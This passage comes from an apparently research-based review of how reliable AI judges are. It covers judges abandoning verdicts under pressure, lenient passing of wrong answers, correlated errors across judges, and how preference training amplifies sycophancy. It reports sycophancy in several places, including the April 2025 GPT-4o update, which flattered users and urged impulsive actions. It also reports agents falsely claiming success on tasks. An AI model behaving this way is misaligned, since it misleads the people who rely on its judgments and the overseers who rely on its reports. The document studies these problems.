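In the tasks with reference labels, 56–63% of the changes under scripted pressure were harmful, meaning that they moved the verdict away from the label. With the adaptive persuader, the share was 70%. Kim and Khashabi found that models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones in every format, but most changes can still be harmful because a judge that is usually right has more right verdicts to change.

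Suppose a judge gives 100 two-way verdicts, 80 right and 20 wrong, and then changes 30% of each group. It loses 24 right verdicts and corrects 6 wrong ones. It has shown no preference for giving up right verdicts, but 80% of its changes are harmful and its accuracy falls from 80% to 62%. More generally, if *a* is the judge's accuracy before the challenge, *r* the share of right verdicts it gives up and *w* the share of wrong ones, then

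harmful share = a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·w)

When *r* and *w* are equal, they cancel out and the harmful share is *a*, so indiscriminate changes look more harmful when the judge is more accurate.

A judge can also give up wrong verdicts more often than right ones and still lose accuracy. Kim and Khashabi found that models gave up an average of 45.2% of right answers and 66.4% of wrong ones when challenged by a reply with full reasoning. The next table applies these rates to judges of different accuracy, assuming that someone challenges all 100 verdicts and that the rates stay the same.

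| Accuracy before | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Harmful share of changes | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 | 33 | 41% | 61% |
| 60% | 27 | 27 | 51% | 59% |
| 70% | 32 | 20 | 61% | 58% |
| 80% | 36 | 13 | 73% | 57% |
| 90% | 41 | 7 | 86% | 56% |

The challenges raise a judge's accuracy if it starts below about 60% and lower it if it starts above that. They also erase most of the difference between good and bad judges, since all five end up between 56% and 61%. In practice, a more accurate judge would probably give up fewer of its correct verdicts, so the real losses in accuracy might be smaller.

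This arithmetic limits what the harmful share in *Jagged Judges* can show. The paper states that the judges' sycophancy "consistently" overpowered accurate reassessment, but it does not report how accurate their first verdicts were. If the judges were right 60% of the time on these borderline texts, indiscriminate changes would produce a harmful share of 60%. If they were right 75% of the time, the same share would mean they gave up wrong verdicts twice as readily as right ones. In either case, the finding that challenges usually lowered accuracy stands, because harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones.

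Accuracy falls by much less than the share of verdicts that change, because helpful changes offset some of the harmful ones. If 14% of two-way verdicts change after one expression of doubt and 60% of those changes are harmful, accuracy falls by about 3 percentage points. If the persuader changes 55% of verdicts and 70% of those changes are harmful, it falls by about 22 points. These estimates are rough because the published harmful shares combine both formats and exclude the political tasks, but they suggest that sustained persuasion reduces accuracy far more than a single mild challenge does.

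The expert's note made Claude Opus 4.7 less accurate in the test by Brown and colleagues for the same reason. Opus gave up a larger share of its wrong verdicts than of its right ones, but three quarters of its verdicts had been right to begin with.

Studies of chat assistants also reach opposite conclusions depending on which answers the researchers challenge. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, tested three assistants on mathematics and medical questions and found that rebuttals led to a correct answer in 43.5% of cases and to an incorrect one in 14.7%, so about three quarters of the changes were improvements. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) challenges an assistant in later turns only if its first answer to a medical question was correct, so every change it counts in those turns is harmful. That is a sensible way to measure how often patients could talk an assistant out of good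 advice, but it cannot show whether challenges do more harm than good.

In real use, the effect depends on how well informed the challenger is. *Jagged Judges* challenged every verdict, whereas a well-informed developer would mostly challenge the wrong ones. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 texts, and the developer objects to all 20 of its mistakes and to 5 of its correct verdicts. Even if the judge gives in every time, 20 of the 25 changes are improvements. The same judge could give up most of its correct verdicts if the developer were poorly informed.

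### How an overconfident judge gives in so easily

An overconfident judge can still give up a verdict easily, because the outcome depends on how far an objection lowers its confidence as well as on how confident it was at first. For example, a judge could be 95% confident in verdicts that are right 75% of the time, and its confidence could still drop below 50% as soon as someone disagrees.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separated the two tendencies in an experiment on answering questions. The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, by asking it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They measured its confidence from its token probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy. They then told it another model's answer and how often that model was right,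 and asked for a final choice. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could have it agree, disagree or give no answer, and could set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. Some versions of the second prompt showed Gemma its first answer, and others hid it.

Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible, compared with 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated with the answer hidden but 21 points too high with the answer visible. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, showing it no longer reduced how often Gemma changed its answer, so the cause seems to be a bias toward its own answers. In a separate test, the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one, and Gemma usually changed it, which shows that it wasn't merely copying the answer it was shown.

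Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. With only two options, a model should ignore advice that is right 50% of the time, because it carries no information. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched to the opposite answer unless its initial confidence was above 77%. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, a model should switch only when its own confidence is below 60%. Gemma's threshold was 92%, and 96% for an adviser who is right 70% of the time.

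Overall, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants, while supporting advice raised it by about the right amount. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall 17 points, to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would take its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch.

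The two errors have opposite effects, so they can partly cancel. When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma's final confidence was on average 9 points too high if that answer was visible and 30 points too low if it was hidden. In an ordinary conversation a model's earlier answers are visible to it, so by this measure Gemma would keep slightly too much confidence in its first answer. The judges in *Jagged Judges* could also see their first verdicts, but many gave them up. One likely reason is that they were given arguments or challenged repeatedly, while Gemma received a single answer with no explanation.

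Kumaran and colleagues found that a larger Gemma model, GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep their first answer when it was visible. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. These models are now old and were answering factual questions, so the exact thresholds may not apply to current judges. Still, the experiment shows that the same model can be too confident in its own answer and too responsive to criticism.

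The two tendencies also appear together in longer conversations. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that eventually gave up an answer began with an average stated confidence of 4.2 out of 5, and their confidence fell with each round of persuasion until they changed their answers. Models that started with lower confidence gave in more readily, so stated confidence partly predicted which answers would last, but a score above 4 didn't guarantee that one would.

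A sentence that expresses only confidence or doubt can also change what a model does. *Nudgeability* (2026) gave reasoning models a choice between answering a question and delegating it. Confident wording made them answer more often, and doubtful wording made them delegate more often. The largest differences were over 60 percentage points. Whether a model changed its choice on a question was only weakly related to whether it could answer that question correctly without help. If judges behave similarly, an expression of doubt may lower a judge's confidence without helping it identify which of its verdicts are wrong.

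Models can also become more confident when they are opposed. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, the debaters privately stated their chance of winning. Their average confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3% as they read more of the other side's arguments. Since only one side can win, the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but in 61.7% of the debates both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

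Confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when each model debated a copy of itself. It rose from 50.0% to 57.1% even when the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Asking the debaters to consider why their opponent might win reduced the increase to about 3 points.

These figures measure a model's confidence that it will win with its assigned side, not that the side is correct. Prasad and Nguyen compare them with an earlier study of college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average, so some overconfidence is normal in this role. The contrast with *Jagged Judges* probably comes from the different tasks. A debater has instructions to rebut the other side and keeps adding its own arguments to the conversation, which may make it stick to them more firmly, as seeing its own answer did for Gemma. A judge has no side to defend and may treat a challenge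 as a request to reconsider. The same model could therefore become more certain when debating but give up its verdict when judging.

### Judges that answer only once

Most judges give one verdict and never receive a reply, as *Jagged Judges* acknowledges. For these judges, its most relevant result is that 2–9% of verdicts changed without a challenge. A judge's tendency to give in to objections doesn't make a benchmark score less accurate when nobody objects. Kim and Khashabi's results also favour the single verdict, since the side-by-side format had the highest net correction rate. The rates of 50% or more under sustained pressure are not error rates for ordinary grading.

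Even if a judge answers only once, its first prompt can contain an objection, as in the tests with an expert's note. Fanous and colleagues found that assistants gave in slightly more often to a pre-emptive rebuttal (61.8%) than to one made during the conversation (56.5%).

Some developers might also challenge a judge unintentionally by asking it to check its work. The mild doubt in *Jagged Judges* was a request to "reconsider carefully", which could easily appear in an automated second step. A single such request changed 14% of two-way verdicts on mostly borderline texts, and over longer conversations the changes did more harm than good. A developer who wants a second check should measure whether it improves accuracy.

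The danger is greater where judges review appeals, a use that the Meta researchers expect to grow. Suppose a judge blocks 100 posts, 80 of them rightly, and every author appeals with a detailed argument. At the average reversal rates that Kim and Khashabi measured for such arguments, the judge would restore 36 posts that break the rules and 13 that don't. Authors have no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly allows a post, so those mistakes would remain. The appeals would therefore make moderation more permissive, even though the judge would reverse a larger share of its wrong decisions than of its right ones.

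## Leniency: passing wrong answers, and what that does to scores and rankings

Judges pass many wrong answers even when nobody has argued with them or told them what to expect. This leniency distorts benchmark scores and can change which model ranks higher.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Jain and colleagues used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Language models wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes, and experts labelled nearly 6,000 comments from six of those models as valid or invalid. An invalid comment gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Fourteen models then judged the comments, using the assignment, the test results and a corrected program.

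Most of the judges passed over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Invalid comments made up only about 7.5% of the total. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%) but passed the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

Jain and colleagues call this pattern "agreeableness bias" and define it as a high true positive rate with a low true negative rate. The name suggests a wish to please, which the experiment did not test. The prompts included no claim that a comment was good, so the judges had no opinion to agree with. "Leniency" is a better name because it describes the result without assuming a cause.

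The prompt may have made the judges somewhat more lenient. It presented the comments as a teaching assistant's, though with a warning that they might be invalid, and its worked example showed a comment labelled "valid". Judges can accept more answers when most of the examples in their prompt are passes. But judges are also lenient in studies with quite different prompts.

### Missing the error or passing by default

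A judge may pass a wrong answer because it looks for a fault and doesn't find one, or because it is unsure and treats "valid" as the default. A stricter instruction could change the default, but it would not help a judge find errors beyond its ability.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can separate a judge's leniency from its ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The theory assumes that a judge forms an impression of each answer's quality and passes the answer if that impression is above some threshold. Impressions of good answers follow one bell curve, and impressions of bad answers follow another with a lower average. The distance between the curves measures the judge's ability, and the threshold measures its leniency.

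If the two curves are equally wide, a judge that passes 96% of good answers and rejects 25% of bad ones has curves about 1.1 standard deviations apart. With the same ability and a neutral threshold, it would judge about 70% of both good and bad answers correctly. By this account both explanations are partly right, because a lenient threshold makes the judge pass bad answers much more often than it rejects good ones, but it would make many errors at any threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates also give a distance of 1.1, so it may have been stricter without being better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

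Passing an answer when in doubt can be reasonable. When 92.5% of comments are valid, a judge with this ability would maximize plain accuracy by being even more lenient, rejecting only about 4% of the invalid ones. But judges are also lenient when bad outputs are common, so the rarity of errors doesn't fully explain their leniency.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models as judges of solutions to recent mathematical olympiad problems. Experts had labelled each of 1,860 steps, and 42% were wrong, but the weaker judges marked almost every step correct. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both passed about 98% of the correct steps, but GPT-4.1 rejected only 14% of the wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 44%. In signal detection terms, the distance between the curves for correct and wrong steps (d′) was 1.0 for GPT-4.1, 1.8 for Claude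 Sonnet 4 and 2.4 for GPT-5, the best judge.

Judges that were better at solving hard mathematics problems generally ranked higher, as we would expect if the weaker ones could not find the errors. Reasoning for longer also helped. On a measure that combines the true positive and true negative rates, gpt-oss-120B scored 61 at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest.

Judges given little instruction seem to lean toward passing answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models the correct answer to each of 600 very hard questions and asked them whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer matched it. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, or about 21 errors per 600 verdicts. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge passed. With a long prompt containing detailed instructions and examples, that share fell to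 52%, while accuracy hardly changed. The longer prompt therefore mostly replaced wrong passes with wrong rejections, as raising the threshold for a pass would.

Reasoning effort made no difference to accuracy or leniency in this test, unlike in the one by Pandit and colleagues, probably because a judge with the correct answer in its prompt has little searching to do. The reference labels came largely from verdicts on which at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, so the study could not detect a mistake that nearly all of them shared.

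Some judges also pass answers with no content to check, so not every wrong pass comes from missing a subtle error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checking, reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the rate of wrong passes to 81% for Llama-3-70B, but only to 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for o1.

A judge may also notice a fault but still pass the answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models grade answers to trivia questions against reference answers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as a list of the Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" instead of "Edward VI". The prompt included the full name, so the judge probably detected the difference and accepted the answer as good enough. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longer prompt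 may have worked partly by making the standard clearer.

A more direct test would have judges list the faults they find before giving a verdict. If the list omits the real fault, the judge missed it, but if the judge lists the fault and still passes the answer, the cause is a lenient standard or a default of passing answers. The judges in Jain and colleagues' study wrote a short analysis of each comment before classifying it, so the material for such a test already exists.

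### Other tasks, and judges that are too strict

Leniency is also common among judges of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recorded runs in which an agent used websites, phone apps or desktop programs. People had labelled 57% of the runs as failures. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all the judges, and about two to one among the strongest. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept a task the agent had not finished.

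Many of these failures ended with the agent claiming success. The judges saw both screenshots and the agent's written account, but they relied mainly on the account. Removing the text changed 23% of the verdicts, compared with 5–7% for changes to the screenshots. This reliance is closer to agreeableness in the ordinary sense, since the judge accepts what the agent says about its own work. But it isn't clear evidence of agreeableness, because the text also describes what the agent did, and the judges' accuracy fell by 7 points without it.

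The next table includes some of these judges and two from *Checking the Checkers*.

| Judge | Task | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Computer use | 99.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | Computer use | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Computer use | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| A language model | Mathematics | 83.8% | 66.4% |
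| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 60.8% | 98.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge of computer use and was only slightly biased. On a harder subset of 284 runs, both its rates fell to 70%, while Qwen3-VL-30B rejected 1.5% of the failures. So on ordinary work, the best judges of 2026 do not typically show the extreme rates that Jain and colleagues found, but weaker judges can do even worse on hard cases.

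Claude Haiku 4.5 was somewhat too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers, was much stricter and rejected 39% of correct answers. The wrong answers it was given to judge were ones that researchers had deliberately corrupted, which may have made them easier to catch.

Other studies find both lenient and strict judges. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test on human rights, Grok and Gemini missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared judges with human raters on seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts graded on a scale. On six of the seven, every language model judge gave lower average ratings than people did. The researchers suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention.

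A judge can reject a good answer because of its own mistake. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are judging. Their own solutions are more often wrong on hard problems, where 39% of wrong rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, traces some wrong rejections to unusual notation or an unfamiliar method. Still, 60–65% of the errors of its three best judges were wrong passes.

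### From error rates to scores

A judge's effect on a benchmark score follows from its true positive and true negative rates. Suppose a share *q* of a model's answers is good. The judge passes most of these, plus the bad answers that it fails to reject:

observed pass rate = *q* × TPR + (1 − *q*) × (1 − TNR)

where TPR is the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate. With rates of 96% and 25%, a model that is right 80% of the time scores

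0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 91.8%

and a model that is right 60% of the time scores

0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 87.6%.

A 20-point difference in quality becomes a 4.2-point difference in scores. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.21 here. Scores can only fall between 75% and 96%, so a model that never gives a right answer still gets 75%.

The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. For the gap to be twice its standard error, a developer would need about 40 answers from each model if the judge made no errors, but about 420 with this judge. In Jain and colleagues' study, the experts approved 95.4% of the comments by Claude Opus 3 and 86.5% of those by GPT-4. A judge that approved 96% of good comments and rejected 25% of bad ones would reduce that gap from 8.9 percentage points to 1.9.

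Leniency does not raise every score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that an imperfect judge overstates weak models and understates strong ones. The crossover is the level of quality at which wrong passes and wrong rejections balance:

*q* = (1 − TNR) / ((1 − TPR) + (1 − TNR))

When nearly all outputs are good, a judge that wrongly rejects a few of them can underestimate a model's score even if it passes most bad outputs. If a judge accepts 96% of good outputs and rejects 25% of bad ones, its two kinds of error cancel when about 95% of outputs are good, and above that share it underestimates. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates in the programming test, the threshold is about 74%, so that judge would underestimate a model whose comments are 93% valid. The largest error by any single judge in that test was an underestimate, 75.2% for a model that experts put at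 92.8%.

### When the ranking survives

Many developers only want to know which of two models is better. A lenient judge still ranks them correctly as long as its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) are the same for both models and TPR + TNR is greater than 1. The gap between their scores shrinks, but the better model still scores higher.

Thakur and colleagues found that the small model Mistral 7B agreed with people far less than GPT-4 Turbo did on individual answers, yet ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A simple program that checked whether the reference answer appeared in a model's response reached 0.99. But the nine models ranged from small versions of Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, and models that differ this much are easier to rank than close competitors.

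The ranking can reverse if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose the weaker model states its wrong answers so persuasively that the judge catches only 5% of them. Its score becomes 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 95.6%, which puts it above the better model. The table compares this case with cases where the judge treats both models alike.

| Judge | Model that is 80% correct | Model that is 60% correct | Gap |
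|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| Lenient (TPR 96%, TNR 25%) | 91.8% | 87.6% | 4.2 |
| Strict (TPR 61%, TNR 98%) | 49.2% | 37.4% | 11.8 |
| Lenient, but catches only 5% of the weaker model's errors | 91.8% | 95.6% | −3.8 |

The strict judge's scores are much too low, but they preserve more of the gap between the two models than the lenient judge's scores do. If the lenient judge catches 25% of the better model's errors but less than 14.5% of the weaker model's, the ranking reverses. A difference of about 10 points in the catch rate can therefore cancel a 20-point lead in quality. Differences in the true positive rate can have the same effect, for instance if a judge rejects more of one model's correct answers because they contain hedges.

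### How error rates vary with the model being judged

Judges' error rates depend on whose answers they are grading. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers. They measured the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, using only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same trend. The researchers suggest this is because weak models contradict themselves or make other visible slips, while strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake.

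A judge's leniency usually preserves the ranking of two models, because the better model's errors are harder to catch. Suppose a judge passes 96% of correct answers from both models. If it catches 17% of the errors of a model that is right 80% of the time and 68% of the errors of a model that is right 60% of the time, their scores are 93.4% and 70.4%. The gap is 23 points, compared with a true gap of 20. A reversal is more likely when a fluent and generally capable model is less accurate on the task in question.

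Pandit and colleagues found a mild case of that. GPT-5 produced more fully correct olympiad solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's wrong steps were the hardest for the judges to catch. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, made the easiest mistakes to catch.

A judge's error rates can also differ between two models of similar strength. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a balanced accuracy of 59% for Gemma 3's answers and 76% for Qwen's. Mistral Large had 55% and 69%. On mathematics questions, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. Even there, Mistral Large's verdicts put one model 4.6 points ahead when the other was actually 0.3 points ahead. That reversal matters little because the models were nearly equal, but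 an error of the same size would also reverse a real lead of 3 or 4 points.

A judge may be more likely to miss errors that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by marking models' multiple-choice answers against the judge's own answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of better models. Even a perfect model would score only as high as the judge's own accuracy, because it would lose a point wherever the judge was wrong. Most judges don't rely so strictly on their own answers, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

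A judge's favouritism towards models from its own company is difficult to separate from general leniency. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors under every prompt and setting were wrong answers that it passed. The answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers suggest that a preference for a related model could be the cause. But they tested answers from only one model, so Gemini 3.7 Flash might be just as lenient with other companies' models.

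There is also weak evidence that a judge's error rates are similar across models. Jain and colleagues' statistical correction assumes they are the same for every model, and it estimated the quality of models it had not seen to within 1.2 points. The test is weak because so few of the comments were invalid. If a judge's true negative rate differed by 20 points between two models, their scores would change by only about 1.5 points. On harder tasks, where a third or more of the outputs are wrong, the same difference would change them by 7 points or more.

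### Different judges, same mistakes

Different judges often make the same mistakes, so asking several may not catch an error that one misses. In Jain and colleagues' test, either 26% or 29% of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges (the paper gives both figures). If each judge had independently rejected 25% of them, only about 2% would have got past all 14. The judges unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid comments, so the researchers propose a voting rule that lets a minority of judges reject an answer.

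The size of the overlap can be expressed as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes were false claims that one statement contradicted another, so judges can share a tendency to be too harsh as well as too lenient.

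*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a smaller overlap among ten open models, which together were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This also holds when all ten agree, so their unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it appears.

Models of different designs share mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, with three ordinary language models. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a four-option question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. Because more accurate models share more of their errors, a panel of strong judges may be less independent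 than a panel of weak ones.

Some of this overlap comes from the test items rather than from how the models were built. Some answers are hard for anyone to judge, and when a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to share an error. In both cases, a second model's agreement is still no more informative, because the second model would agree for the same reason as the first.

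Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote among their three best judges was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone. They also report that on 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right. This is weak evidence that a better way of combining verdicts could nearly eliminate the errors, because the pool included both very lenient and fairly strict judges. A pool with one judge that passes everything and another that rejects everything would reach 100%.

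## Why training produces these tendencies, and whether training can remove them

Judges from different companies may share mistakes partly because developers train them in similar ways. A language model first learns to predict text, then learns from example conversations (*supervised fine-tuning*), and then usually learns from ratings of its answers (*preference training*). If raters favour answers that express agreement and sound confident, this last stage could make a model both sycophantic and overconfident.

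### How a rater's preference becomes a model's habit

Suppose a user writes that water boils at 100 °C on the summit of Everest, and a model drafts two replies. One confidently agrees, and the other corrects the figure to about 70 °C. Preference training then has three steps:

1. A rater picks the better reply. Some raters will pick the one that agrees, because they share the mistake or because it is pleasant and sounds sure.
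2. The developer trains a *reward model* on many such choices. It gives each reply a score that predicts how raters would compare it with others. If agreement often won, agreement raises the score.
3. The developer trains the language model to write replies that score highly, and it comes to agree more often.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs themselves.

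### What raters prefer

Raters slightly favour replies that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of replies in which people had chosen the more helpful one. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features. Agreement was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

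Agreement is often appropriate, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings and accounted for this by having a model grade both the validity of the user's claim and how far each reply endorsed it.

| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
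|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters picked the more agreeable of two replies about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims. When the claim was an invalid one about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply led by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2 in Community Alignment. The incentive to endorse a mistake therefore depends heavily on who rates the replies and what they are asked to consider.

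*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt, because they favour replies that match their beliefs. The result for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own questions, fits this conjecture, but the three collections differ in many other ways.

Independent raters make mistakes too. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers replies to 266 common misconceptions and did not let them look anything up. The workers generally preferred an explained correction to a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. Adding more raters may not solve the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and that checking whether they agree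 with one another will not remove it.

### What reward models learn

Sharma and colleagues gave the same misconceptions to the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe, because each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure probably also reflects a tendency to score detailed replies higher, since the bare corrections explained nothing.

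Reward models can also favour confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two copies of a reply and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the reply had lost its original comparison with another reply. The copies were otherwise identical, so quality cannot explain the preference. A model trained with such a reward model can get a higher reward by claiming to be sure, whether or not it is right.

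### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens when a developer trains a model against a biased reward. In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by

e^(β × reward)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β is the strength of the optimization, and a larger β lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies another, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards.

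The gap in reward between agreeing with a false claim and disagreeing with it comes from the ratings. If raters prefer agreement 56% of the time, which matches the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, the standard way of fitting a reward model gives a gap of ln(56/44), or 0.24. The table shows how often the model would agree with false claims after training.

| Strength (β) | Raters favour agreement; model starts at 20% | Raters favour agreement; model starts at 1% | Raters favour correction; model starts at 20% |
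|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.3% | 16% |
| 5 | 46% | 3.3% | 7% |
| 10 | 74% | 10% | 2% |

Strong optimization can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into habitual sycophancy. If raters slightly prefer corrections instead, the same training nearly eliminates the sycophancy. The training also changes a model much less if it rarely agreed with false claims to begin with.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement or correction when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a reward model pick the best of a growing number of replies. As the number grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement earned more and decreased on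 the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the reward favoured correction on most prompts.

This two-way effect may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning against it, two forms of sycophancy increased, including biased feedback on users' work. A better reward model reduced sycophancy in a test where the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 replies to the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the replies chosen with Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen with an ideal reward model that always preferred the truth.

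### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The company traced the problem to training. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Shapira and colleagues expect ratings to favour agreement most when they come from the person whose opinion is at stake, as a thumbs-up does.

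But the case does not show how much the ratings contributed on their own. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training changes interacted and that ChatGPT's memory feature strengthened the effect. It also reports that OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests had found nothing wrong. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test aimed at sycophancy.

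### Causes other than preference training

Models can be sycophantic before preference training begins. Sharma and colleagues saw this in Claude 2, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured it in three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table averages the published scores for the three models.

| Type of sycophancy | After learning to predict text | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
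|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Excessive validation in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

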